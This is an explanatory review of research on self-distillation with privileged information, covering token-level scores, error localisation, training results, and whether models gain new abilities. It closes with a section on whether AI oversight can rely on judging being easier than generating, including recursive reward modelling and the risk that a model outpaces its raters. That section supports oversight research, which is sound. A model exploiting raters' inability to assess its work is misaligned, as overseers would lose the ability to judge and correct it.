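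The informed model's score has a similar form, but it compares a token's probabilities with and without a text in the prompt, rather than its probabilities in successful and failed attempts. Some methods come closer to the formula by comparing a helpful text with a misleading one. Even then, the ranking is guaranteed only if the helpful text makes the model predict tokens as they occur in successful attempts and the misleading text makes it predict them as they occur in failed ones, and a text labelled "helpful" may not have that effect.

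### Other reasons for a low score

The informed model may give a token low probability because the token is wrong, or because the attempt uses different wording or a different method from the supplied solution.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the effect of wording with made-up scores. An attempt correctly solves 2z + 3 = 11 after the phrase "Let's think step by step", and the hint in the informed prompt describes the same two steps. The scores still add up to −2.6, and several correct steps have negative scores.

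In thinking models, much of the disagreement between the informed and uninformed predictions occurs at words of hesitation. Qiu and Agarwal measured how much a worked solution changed Qwen3's predictions along fixed attempts, with thinking mode on throughout. The average divergence was 0.27 to 0.52, depending on model size, at words such as "wait", "hmm" and "perhaps", compared with about 0.015 at numbers and mathematical symbols. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because the next digit in a calculation is often nearly certain with or without the solution. But a model that has read the solution has less reason to hesitate, while the uninformed model may need to hesitate to catch its mistakes. Kaur, Ri and colleagues found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) that training on such scores penalised self-correction and made thinking models worse on long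 reasoning traces.

According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, *Privileged, but Biased* (Harne et al., 2026) found that the informed model's predictions followed the wording and method of the supplied solution more closely than they followed correctness. Much of the training signal fell on punctuation and common function words, and the average loss per token did not distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones.

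Correct steps can score low if the attempt uses a different method from the supplied solution. If the solution factorises x² − 5x + 6 and the attempt uses the quadratic formula, the informed model may give the word "formula" a low probability even though the step is correct. The risk is similar when the privileged information is another of the model's own correct attempts. Penalising valid alternatives would make the model's answers less varied. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports that training against a single correct attempt of the model's own can have this effect, so that drawing more answers no longer improves accuracy much.

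The scores can be concentrated on a few tokens even when those tokens aren't errors. In attempts studied in *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), about 3% of tokens had a log ratio of at least 1 in either direction, and these accounted for 52% of the total absolute score. This resembles the pattern in the "Don't include n" example, but a few words of hesitation could produce it just as well as a few mistakes.

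*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior* (2026) points out that a worked solution can change a model's predictions through its structure, notation and style, even if it contains nothing about the problem at hand. Researchers can remove most of this influence by repeating the measurement with a solution to a different problem and subtracting its effect. This does not correct for a reference solution that uses a different method from the attempt. That would require a reference that solves the problem the same way the attempt does, like the corrected attempts in the experiment by Srivatsa and colleagues.

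### Telling right attempts from wrong ones

If token scores track correctness, their average over an attempt should usually differ between right and wrong attempts. The standard measure of this difference is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), or AUC, which is the probability that the average score ranks a randomly chosen right attempt and a randomly chosen wrong one in the expected order. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

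| Study | Model and task | Privileged information | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and Agarwal | Three Qwen3 models, mathematics | Worked solution | 0.45 to 0.57 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, AIME 2025 | A helpful and a misleading explanation | 0.505 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, biology, thinking off | Reference answer | 0.924 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, biology, thinking on | Reference answer | 0.813 |

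Qiu and Agarwal paired a correct and an incorrect attempt at each problem and had two stronger models confirm which was which. They tested whether the incorrect attempts had the larger average divergence. The table gives the range after 100 training steps. Without the solution, the range was 0.50 to 0.56, and none of the differences between results with and without the solution was statistically clear. Earlier in training, the solution helped the 4-billion-parameter model by about 0.08, but only on attempts written with thinking mode off.

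This test could have missed a useful signal. The divergence has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish support for a right step from opposition to a wrong one. Qiu and Agarwal also averaged it over only 512 tokens, starting after the first 512, and in an attempt many thousands of tokens long, the mistake may come much later.

For each attempt, Nguyen and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-luna, write a helpful explanation and a plausible but wrong one. The signed score compared each token's probability given the helpful explanation with its probability given the wrong one, and they averaged it over the whole attempt. On AIME 2025, this average ranked attempts no better than chance. A simpler score, which compared each token's probability with and without the helpful explanation, was negative on average for both correct attempts (−0.033) and incorrect ones (−0.050).

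The explanations may have contributed to this failure. The helpful ones hid some numbers to prevent copying and often included formatting advice, while the misleading ones stated their wrong numbers in full, so the score could reflect these differences as well as the mathematics. An external judge with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs contained the relevant information, though perhaps only a more capable model could use it.

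Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether an explanation written about one attempt merely favours that attempt's wording. In this separate comparison, the AUROC was 0.588 when the explanations were based on the attempt being scored, where 0.5 is chance level. When they were based on another attempt at the same problem, it was 0.512 or 0.416, depending on how they were written. Removing the overlap between the explanation and the scored attempt therefore did not reveal a reliable signal.

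In biology, the score separated right from wrong attempts very well, but it could do so without showing where the mistakes were. The privileged information was a sentence stating the correct answer, so an informed model would naturally give a higher probability to tokens that state that answer than to tokens that state a different one. A large difference at the end of the attempt could produce a high AUROC even if the scores for the reasoning were uninformative. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the AUROC with the final answer left out, which would test this. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, training on the scores raised accuracy in biology and lowered it on AIME, so the AUROC may still be a useful check before training.

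### Scores at the mistake itself

The most direct test is to examine the point where the reasoning fails. For *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) collected three models' wrong attempts at logic puzzles and at mathematics problems of two difficulty levels. One model marked the faulty sentences, and a mark counted only if two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, both accepted it.

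In one of the puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Liam denies the claim "Yara is a knave if and only if she is a knight." That claim is always false, so his denial is true and he is a knight. Qwen3-1.7B worked out that the claim was false, but concluded that Liam's denial was also false and called him a knave.

For each attempt, Maniparambil and colleagues compared the 20 tokens after the first faulty sentence with similar stretches after earlier, sound sentences. They tested whether the informed model's predictions changed more after the fault (the divergence) and whether the attempt's own tokens became less probable (the log ratio). To control for style, they subtracted the effect of a solution or critique written for a different problem.

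They also replaced the worked solution with a critique that quoted faulty passages and explained what was wrong. Either GPT-5.2 or the model itself wrote the critique, with the solution in its prompt. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across the three sets of problems, in units of the standard deviation among the sound stretches of the same attempt. A useful signal would be positive in the third column and negative in the fourth.

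| Model | Information when scoring | Extra divergence after the mistake | Change in log ratio after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Worked solution | −0.17 to 0.14 | −0.14 to 0.17 |
| | Own critique | 0.16 to 0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |
| | GPT-5.2's critique | 0.75 to 0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Worked solution | −0.01 to 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.00 |
| | Own critique | 0.13 to 0.41 | −0.18 to −0.14 |
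| | GPT-5.2's critique | 0.63 to 0.89 | −0.59 to −0.29 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | Worked solution | 0.09 to 0.21 | −0.41 to −0.06 |
| | Own critique | 0.40 to 0.54 | −0.42 to −0.01 |
| | GPT-5.2's critique | 0.76 to 1.20 | −0.62 to −0.43 |

Giving the models a worked solution changed their predictions only slightly more after a mistake than after a correct sentence. Using the larger Qwen3-8B to score Qwen3-1.7B's attempts did not help much. The one notable exception was Olmo-3-32B-Think on the logic puzzles, where the solution lowered the probability of the tokens after the mistake almost as much as GPT-5.2's critique did (−0.41 compared with −0.43).

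The signal is weak partly because the informed model still has to predict the next token of this particular attempt, including its mistakes. Once the attempt contains the claim that Liam's statement is false, "Liam must be a knave" is a natural continuation even for a model that has read the solution. Maniparambil and colleagues also suggest that finding an error takes a search, in which the model compares the attempt with the solution until it finds where they conflict. Scoring doesn't require this search. If the model writes a critique first, it does the search then, and the scoring pass can use the result.

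GPT-5.2's critiques support this only in part, because GPT-5.2 is also a much more capable model. The fairer comparison is between a model's scores with the solution and its scores with its own critique. Olmo-3-32B-Think's own critiques raised the extra divergence from at most 0.21 to at least 0.40, which is good evidence that writing them helped. Qwen3-1.7B's critiques were poor and brought only a small improvement. The model had the information that the attempt was wrong and could name up to five places, yet it quoted a passage within five sentences of a confirmed mistake in only 18% to 21% of attempts, compared with 57% to 67% for GPT-5.2. In the puzzle about Liam, it quoted "Liam is a knave", commented "This is correct" and then copied out the reference answer. This agrees with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that small Qwen3 models could not reliably recognise errors even when they reasoned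 about them with the solution in the prompt.

The quotation in a critique mainly determined where the predictions changed, and the explanation determined whether the attempt's tokens became less probable. When Qwen3-8B scored the logic puzzles with GPT-5.2's full critiques, the change in log ratio was −0.79. With only the quotations it was +0.21, so the tokens after the mistake became more probable. Repeating a faulty sentence in the prompt without explaining that it is wrong can make similar text more likely.

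A full critique also made the informed model more likely to reconsider after a mistake, while the worked solution alone did not. Maniparambil and colleagues looked at tokens after a mistake where the information had a strong effect. With the critique, the model's first choice in the logic puzzles was a word such as "wait" or "but" at 23.9% of these tokens, compared with 7.7% after sound sentences. With the worked solution, the figure was 4.9% in both places.

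"Don't include n" is a comment on this particular attempt, so it is more like a critique than a reference solution. It identifies the flaw in a one-line attempt, where there are few places the flaw could be, so its success is weak evidence that a worked solution would reveal an error in thousands of tokens of reasoning. However, Hübotter and colleagues have indirect evidence that the position of the scores matters in longer programs, because training with a separate score for each token worked better than training with the average score over the attempt.

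*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps. It compares 16 forms of privileged information across three models and three benchmarks. The forms most useful for training were those that produced a strong signal at the faulty steps, not those that most improved the informed model's own performance. Choosing information by the overall size of the divergence could favour misleading information, because that also changes a model's predictions.

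### Choosing what to write next

A score that fails to locate past mistakes might still help a model avoid the next one. To test this, Qiu and Agarwal cut attempts just before an error and had the uninformed model write four different continuations of 128 tokens each. One selector chose the continuation that the uninformed model found most probable. The other chose the continuation whose probability rose most when the model was given the solution, as measured by the average log ratio. The model then finished each chosen continuation four times without the solution.

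| Model | Correct after uninformed choice | Correct after informed choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.4% | 63.1% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.7% | 74.3% | +0.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 79.3% | −1.2 points |

Only the smallest model's gain was statistically clear, and it did not recur on a second set of problems, where the differences were −1.0, +4.8 and −0.4 points. Before they finished testing the larger models, Qiu and Agarwal had decided not to claim even weak evidence of a general benefit unless at least two sizes improved on the first set.

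They also tested single tokens. At 135 points where the divergence was high, they made Qwen3-4B continue once with its own preferred token and once with the token preferred by the training target, which used the solution. The model finished the attempt four times from each token, without access to the solution. An oracle that always picked the token with the better results would have gained 11.3 percentage points over always using the model's own choice.

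The oracle's gain is probably overstated, because the same four completions per token were used both to choose the token and to measure the result. If both tokens led to a correct answer half the time, picking the one that did better in four tries each would still appear to gain almost 14 percentage points. The true gain available at these 135 positions could therefore be much smaller than 11 percentage points.

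Qiu and Agarwal then trained a critic to predict which token would do better. It ranked tokens no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.452, and following its choices gained 0.6 points. The critic saw only the problem, the attempt so far and the proposed token, so its failure is weak evidence about how well a model could choose if it saw the solution. Always using the target's preferred token is a more direct test, and it gained 2.0 points, compared with 1.1 for choosing between the two tokens at random.

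## Can a model learn to do unaided what it does when informed?

A model can learn to do this to some extent. Training a model to match the predictions of a copy of itself that gets extra information has raised its unaided accuracy in programming, science and some mathematics. But in mathematics, much of the gain remains when the copy gets no extra information, and models that reason at length often get worse. So far the training seems mostly to make existing abilities easier to use.

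### How the training works

In self-distillation, the informed model (the teacher) rescores an attempt by the uninformed model (the student), and a training program adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's. For a task x, an attempt y and privileged information f, Hübotter and colleagues minimise

loss = Σ KL( p(· | x, y<t) ‖ p(· | x, f, y<t) )

where the sum runs over the positions t and y<t is the attempt up to that position. The program treats the teacher's predictions as fixed. Otherwise it could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore f.

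Some methods, including the one in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, put the teacher's distribution first in the divergence. Robert and Qader show that the push on each token is then proportional to the teacher's probability minus the student's. In the invented example about the range from 1 to n, the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gave it 0.09, so the push on it is −0.81. The push on the closing bracket is +0.80.

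The usual alternative to self-distillation is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning from checkable rewards. It gives every token in an attempt the same credit, which is the attempt's reward minus the average reward of its group of attempts. Another alternative is to imitate correct texts, but a model trained only that way can make further errors after a mistake that those texts never contain. Self-distillation avoids this by training the student on its own attempts.

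Rescoring can make each training step substantially slower even though the teacher writes nothing. Robert and Qader cite a measurement on Qwen3-8B in which, at an equal budget, each step took 20.6 seconds with self-distillation and 11.2 seconds with GRPO, although self-distillation needed fewer steps.

### Results on programs and science questions

Hübotter and colleagues used self-distillation to raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6 from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts. It still beat GRPO when they averaged the scores over each attempt, so that every token got the same credit. Some of the advantage therefore comes from what the feedback contains, even when it doesn't single out particular tokens.

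The student also became better than its first teacher. The table compares the student's unaided accuracy after 60 steps with the teacher's accuracy before training, when it wrote its own programs using the extra information.

| Information given to the teacher | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the failed program | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct program from the student's other attempts, if any | 42.4% | 42.6% |
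| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed program | 39.3% | 44.5% |

A teacher that shares the student's weights can improve along with the student, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a student whose teacher was frozen at its original weights still reached 48.8%. A likelier reason is that the first teacher had feedback on one attempt, while the student learned from feedback on many. When the teacher was allowed to change slowly, the best result rose to about 50%. When the teacher copied the student's weights at every step, the best result was only 36.1%, and training eventually broke down.

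These figures show how well the model learned a particular set of problems. Kim and colleagues point out that training and evaluation used the same 131 problems, although training used only half of the tests for each problem. The comparison with GRPO is fair because GRPO had the same advantage, but the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 is unfair because it scored 40.5% without training on the problems.

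The science results come from separate test questions. Across four sciences and a tool-use task, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The largest difference was in chemistry, where self-distillation raised Olmo3-7B-Instruct from 22.8% to 80.0% in five hours of training, while GRPO reached at most 57.5%. GRPO did better in biology for both models tested. Kim and colleagues note that the chemistry questions fall into only six main types, so the test questions closely resemble the training questions.

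Self-distillation helped larger models more. It was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models, clearly better on the larger ones, and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to larger models using information in the prompt better, which makes them better teachers. They tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

Training the student on correct programs written by the teacher raised accuracy to only 42.7% and did more damage to the student's other abilities. Its average score on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 41.4, compared with 42.4 after self-distillation.

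### Training on a single hard problem

Self-distillation can also be used to search for a solution, by training a model on one problem until it solves it. Hübotter and colleagues tried this on 19 hard contest problems. Nine of these were very hard, meaning that 64 ordinary attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution. The model made 16 attempts, received the test output for each, updated its weights and tried again. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from such a problem until one attempt succeeds.

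Within 2,750 attempts, self-distillation solved the very hard problems 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for fresh attempts and 35.6% for a continuing conversation with feedback. It needed about a third as many attempts as either alternative to reach a 22% chance of success. On the full set of 19 problems, self-distillation succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 72.3% for fresh attempts and 68.4% for the conversation.

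Even with feedback on one failed attempt in its prompt, the original model almost never solved these problems, and its success rate on most of them was 0%. Its predictions still moved the student in a useful direction, and the small changes added up over many rounds. When a long conversation fills the prompt, its oldest messages have to be dropped, but training stores their effect in the weights.

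### When a perfect teacher has nothing to teach

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) uses a simple task to prove that a teacher can succeed every time and still leave its student unchanged. A model must write T binary digits, and a checker accepts the string only if all the digits are the same. The student chooses each digit at random, with equal probability. Two of the 2^T possible strings are acceptable, so the student succeeds with probability 2^(1−T), or about 0.2% for ten digits.

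The teacher's privileged information is the student's complete attempt. Suppose the teacher looks up the attempt's last digit and predicts that digit at every position. If the teacher wrote its own string this way, all the digits would match, so it would always succeed.

But the training program has the teacher score the student's attempt. If an attempt begins 0, 1, 1, the last digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 to the student, so after these three digits the teacher predicts 0 in half of all such attempts and 1 in the other half. The best the student can do is match the average, 50% for each digit, which it already predicts. Training therefore changes nothing, and the student's success rate stays at 0.2%.

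The general rule behind the example concerns the version of the loss that puts the teacher's distribution first. Feng and colleagues show that the expected loss splits into two parts:

average KL(teacher ‖ student) = average KL(teacher ‖ mean teacher) + average KL(mean teacher ‖ student)

The mean teacher is the average of the teacher's predictions over all the hidden information possible given what the student can see. The student can't affect the first part, so it can only learn to match the mean teacher.

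The same effect appears when users ask for a sorted list without stating the order. If 60% of users want ascending order and 10% want descending order, a teacher that is given each user's preference can always write the right program. A student trained on the teacher's predictions learns only the percentages, not which order the next user wants.

In the task with binary digits, however, the student has everything it needs. It could succeed every time by choosing the first digit at random and then repeating it. The teacher never conveys this strategy because it follows the last digit of the attempt instead of the first. The student would have learned the strategy if it had imitated strings that the teacher wrote itself, since those contain only zeros or only ones.

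The proof shows that a teacher's success doesn't guarantee its student's, but training on worked solutions may still work. The answer to a mathematics problem, unlike a random digit, follows from the problem, and a student can in principle fit the teacher's predictions on every problem in its training set. Feng and colleagues also prove that the benefit survives averaging if the teacher's changes, on average, favour tokens that raise the student's own chance of success.

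### Learning to be confident without the solution

Imitating the teacher's answers would work for the binary digits, but in mathematics it can do serious harm. Kim and colleagues studied this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model whose accuracy rose from 30% to 98% when it had a full solution in its prompt. They counted ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". Answers written without the solution averaged 182.5 of these words, and answers written with it averaged 8.8. The informed answers were much shorter, but length explains only part of the drop, because the rate also fell from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

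They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without a solution, and separately on 800 correct answers written with one. The table shows the percentage of competition mathematics problems solved in each of four sets.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Answers written without a solution | Answers written with a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
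| AMC 2023 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

Both sets contained only correct answers, so errors in the training text can't explain the difference. A student that copies the informed model's confident style goes straight to some result without checking it or trying alternatives.

Self-distillation on the student's own attempts had a similar but smaller effect. When the teacher saw full solutions, self-distillation lowered the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Giving the teacher only the short write-up of the solution did less harm.

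To test whether losing words that express uncertainty caused the decline, Kim and colleagues penalised those words during GRPO. Accuracy fell, but by less than under self-distillation. The penalty also shortened the answers, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of losing those words from the effect of losing the reasoning that comes with them.

The number of training problems may explain why self-distillation did so well in chemistry and programming. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on at most 128 mathematics problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. It lowered scores on unseen problems most when the training set was small, but even with the full set of about 14,000, the model scored lower on them than it had before training. A model may need to hesitate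 when it faces a new kind of problem, even though hesitation is mostly wasted effort on familiar ones.

Kaur and colleagues trained five thinking models with full solutions, and all five became less accurate on average across three sets of competition problems. The drops ranged from 0.8 points for OLMo-7B-Think to 6.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, which went from 37.2% to 30.8%. The trained models did as well as before, or better, when they had to stop after 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They did worse when they were allowed more than 30,000 tokens, the setting in which thinking models normally do best.

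The training attempts stopped at 4,096 tokens, which might have taught the models to be brief. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because when a larger model, Qwen3-8B, taught Qwen3-1.7B on attempts of the same length, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher also had the solution, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0%. Giving a model's informed copy only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution.

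Suppressed hesitation still isn't a complete explanation. *Purified OPSD* (Shen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on full solutions, after which "wait" became more than twice as common in the model's answers while other words of uncertainty became rarer. Accuracy did not improve, so a model can evidently repeat the word without reconsidering its answer.

### Training without the privileged information

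A student may improve under an informed teacher without learning anything from the privileged information. A reference-free control tests for this by repeating the same training run with that information removed from the teacher's prompt.

If the teacher in such a run has the same weights and prompt as the student, it makes the same predictions, so the loss is zero and the student learns nothing. But many experiments, including those in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, run the teacher in thinking mode while the student writes its training attempts without it. Their predictions then differ even if neither has the solution.

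Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, used this arrangement to train Qwen3-1.7B. They prepared six versions of the privileged information for each of 5,319 mathematics problems, from the bare answer (about 13 tokens) to the complete reasoning trace (about 4,900). In one control run the teacher had no privileged information, and in another it had the answer to a different problem. The table shows how many percentage points the trained student gained over the original model on problems solved in thinking mode.

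| Information given to the teacher | Problems like those in training | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| The answer to another problem | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| The right answer | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| A polished solution | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| The complete reasoning trace | +2.4 | +2.3 |

Most of the gain appeared without any extra information, and a wrong answer worked about as well as no information. The polished solution added 1.3 points on problems like those in training, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six versions. The complete trace helped less than the polished solution, though it was nearly ten times as long.

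The results for another model, SmolLM3-3B, are more favourable to the solution. After 50 steps, the student trained with the complete trace scored 2.0 points higher than the one trained with no information. After 100 steps, the students trained with no information, the answer or the complete trace all scored worse than the original model, but the one trained with the trace had lost least. Results from outside the Qwen family matter because, as Robert and Qader note, even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models.

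The content of the information matters somewhat, too. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a problem's solution with one of the same length from another problem, Qwen's accuracy was about two points lower. They ran each of these comparisons only once.

Other groups have found even less benefit from giving the teacher the solution to the problem at hand. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) report that it gave no consistent advantage across model sizes, datasets and thinking modes, and that another problem's solution worked better on several mathematics benchmarks. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior* also reports gains from other problems' solutions. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared complete solutions with shorter descriptions, such as the name of a suitable strategy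 or the type of problem. The best choice depended on the task and the student's size, and how much the teacher and student initially disagreed did not predict it.

### Thinking mode as the real advantage

In the Transmission stage of their audit, Qiu and Agarwal separated the effect of the solution from the effect of thinking mode. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 for 100 steps and set the mode independently for the teacher, the student's training attempts and the final test. When all three used the same mode, standard self-distillation brought no lasting improvement. In the two larger models, the largest lasting gains came when the teacher used thinking mode and the student worked without it in both training and testing.

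In that arrangement, students did better when their teachers saw only the problem and not the solution. They scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher, from the smallest model to the largest, though the first difference could be due to chance. Early on, the solution had helped slightly, and students whose teachers saw it were one or two points ahead after 20 steps.

Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern reasoning arbitrage. The model already reasons better in thinking mode, and training carries some of that advantage over to its ordinary answers. A model can still write out its steps with thinking mode off, so a student may learn to reason more fully in its visible answer, though the audit does not establish the mechanism.

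The effect of training also depends on whether the student writes its training attempts in thinking mode. When Zhang and colleagues had the students do so, training made both Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B worse instead of better, although the problems, solutions and final test stayed the same. Similarly, Kaur and colleagues found that training on attempts written in thinking mode lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 59.1% to 53.2%, while training on attempts written without it left accuracy at 59.0%.

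Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the penalty on words such as "wait" was to blame, by removing those words from the loss or giving them less weight. The students used the words about as often as before and were no more accurate. This is only weak evidence against Kim and colleagues' explanation, because the test used attempts written without thinking mode, where training was not doing damage.

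### When only the solution can help

If teacher and student both use thinking mode, a teacher without the solution starts with the same predictions as the student, so the student never changes. Any gain must come from what the researchers add to the teacher's prompt. Standard self-distillation usually fails in this setting, but a modified version does better.

The modification, which Shen and colleagues call Purified OPSD, uses a second teacher that sees the solution but not the problem. Its predictions are meant to show how the solution changes the model's behaviour regardless of the question. The method divides the first teacher's probabilities by the second teacher's, and applies the resulting ratio to the original model's predictions:

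target(token) ∝ p(token | problem) × [ p(token | problem, solution) / p(token | solution) ]^(1/β)

All three probabilities also depend on the attempt so far. A larger β keeps the target closer to the original model. The table shows the calculation for one position, with invented probabilities and β = 1.

| Next token | Problem only | Problem and solution | Solution only | Ratio | Purified target |
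|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Standard self-distillation would lower the probability of "wait" to 5%. The purified target leaves it at 36%, because seeing the solution makes hesitation less likely whether or not the model also sees the problem. The target still raises the probability of 7 from 20% to 48%.

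Shen and colleagues argue that ordinary self-distillation fails because the student memorises shortcuts from the solution. Their evidence is that the change caused by the solution alone was larger than the teacher's total change. But a worked solution often reveals the problem it solves, so a model that sees only the solution may also make useful corrections. The size of the change caused by the solution alone therefore doesn't show how much of it came from shortcuts.

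Qiu and Agarwal tested the method independently, with teacher and student both in thinking mode. After 100 steps, the Qwen3 models trained with purified targets were 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting accuracy, while those trained in the standard way were 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. OLMo-3-7B-Think started at 55.8% and rose to 58.5% with the purified target, but fell to 52.4% with the standard one. The OLMo runs differed only in the target, so the divergence measure can't explain the difference in their results.

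This is the best evidence that a student can benefit from the solution given to its teacher. However, the gains are small, and these runs lack a control in which the teacher is given the solution to a different problem. In other experiments, such mismatched solutions also changed the student, so some of the gain may not depend on the teacher having the solution to the right problem.

Two other methods try to make the solution more useful. *MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) makes several copies of the solution, hides different parts of each, and averages the teacher's predictions across them so that no single line of reasoning dominates. Across four models, this scored 4 to 5 points higher than standard self-distillation. *PAST* gives the teacher the student's complete attempt as well as the solution, and trains the teacher before it teaches. With Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy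 rose from 38.6% to 48.4%, compared with 42.8% for standard self-distillation. Providing the attempt without training the teacher gave 43.4%, and training the teacher without the attempt gave 42.9%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, a single run gained less than one point.

The main comparisons for these two methods have no reference-free control, so we can't tell from them how much the solution contributed. Their results for the standard method also conflict with other work. Liu and colleagues report that it raised Qwen3-1.7B from 37.0% to 41.2% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Kaur and colleagues report a fall of 6.4 points on the same three competitions. The mode of the training attempts could explain the difference, but Feng and colleagues trained in thinking mode and also found a gain. Until someone reconciles these results, improvements over "standard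 self-distillation" are hard to compare between papers.

### New ability or easier access?

In mathematics, the evidence suggests that the model mainly gains easier access to abilities it already has. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that Qwen3-1.7B had never solved in four attempts without thinking mode. With thinking mode on, the original model solved those problems 62% of the time. The pattern was the same whether or not the teacher had a solution.

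Qiu and Agarwal looked for new abilities more directly, by training on problems that a model had failed in all 12 attempts. After 16 passes through these problems without thinking mode, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rose by 25 to 48 percentage points. The model may already have been able to solve some of these problems, since a rare success may not appear in 12 attempts and the automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers.

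They therefore repeated the training on problems for which two judges had confirmed that all 16 attempts failed. After training, the students solved these problems only 3.2% to 7.2% of the time without thinking mode, compared with 61.7% to 78.2% with it. Even on problems they had trained on, the students did not reliably learn to do without thinking mode what they could do with it. The sets were small, with 60, 24 and 11 problems for the three model sizes, and 16 passes amounted to only about 30, 12 and 6 updates, so longer training might do better.

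In the last stage of the audit, called Expression, Qiu and Agarwal tested whether students could learn to make repairs. GPT-5.6-Sol took a set of failed attempts, marked an error in each, and wrote an instruction for fixing it. The teacher used the instruction and the solution to continue correctly from the error, and the students trained on these continuations. They learned to predict similar corrections on new problems. But when they had to continue from an error themselves, they succeeded less often than students trained with standard self-distillation.

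Replacing all the standard training with corrections also lowered accuracy on competition problems, leaving the 4-billion-parameter model 7.3 points below its original version and the 8-billion-parameter model 2.4 points below its own. The repair test had only 25 and 20 held-out problems, and the original models already solved 86% to 92% of them, so there was little room to improve. Still, this is a clear case of a student model that could predict good corrections but did not make them more often.

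The strongest evidence that self-distillation can teach a model something new comes from programming. In the experiment by Hübotter and colleagues, the model failed to solve one of the nine very hard problems in 2,750 fresh attempts or in a conversation of the same length. With self-distillation, it solved the problem after 321 attempts. The original model may have had a tiny chance of writing the solution, but in practice it could not find it. The test results supplied new information at every round, and training accumulated that information in the weights. The experiment doesn't show whether the model became better at any other problem.

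## Can the oversight of AI rely on judging being easier?

Oversight can rely on judging being easier when the overseer has something the AI lacked, such as a test result, or when somebody points out a specific flaw that the overseer can check. It can't when the overseer has to decide unaided that complex work has no serious flaw. On research proposals, which nobody can check quickly, most models agree with experts about as often as a coin toss would.

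### The argument for oversight

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, and a model more capable than its raters may produce work they can't assess. Jan Leike, who then worked at OpenAI on alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that the problem is manageable because evaluation is easier than generation. If he is right, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage when judging the work of an equally capable AI.

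Recursive reward modelling uses this advantage repeatedly. People rate a model's work with help from an AI assistant, developers train a better model on the ratings, and that model then helps people rate harder work. Leike hoped this would work long enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research, though he did not expect it to work indefinitely. People would then mostly evaluate the research instead of doing it.

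Leike's evidence includes the NP problems, but most of it comes from ordinary life. For example, people can tell who is winning a match without being good enough to play in it, and can compare phones without knowing how to build one. The example closest to alignment research is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

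Chance could account for much of that agreement. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the usual share, would still agree 62.5% of the time, because both would reject most papers. Two committees can also agree about a paper and both miss its flaw.

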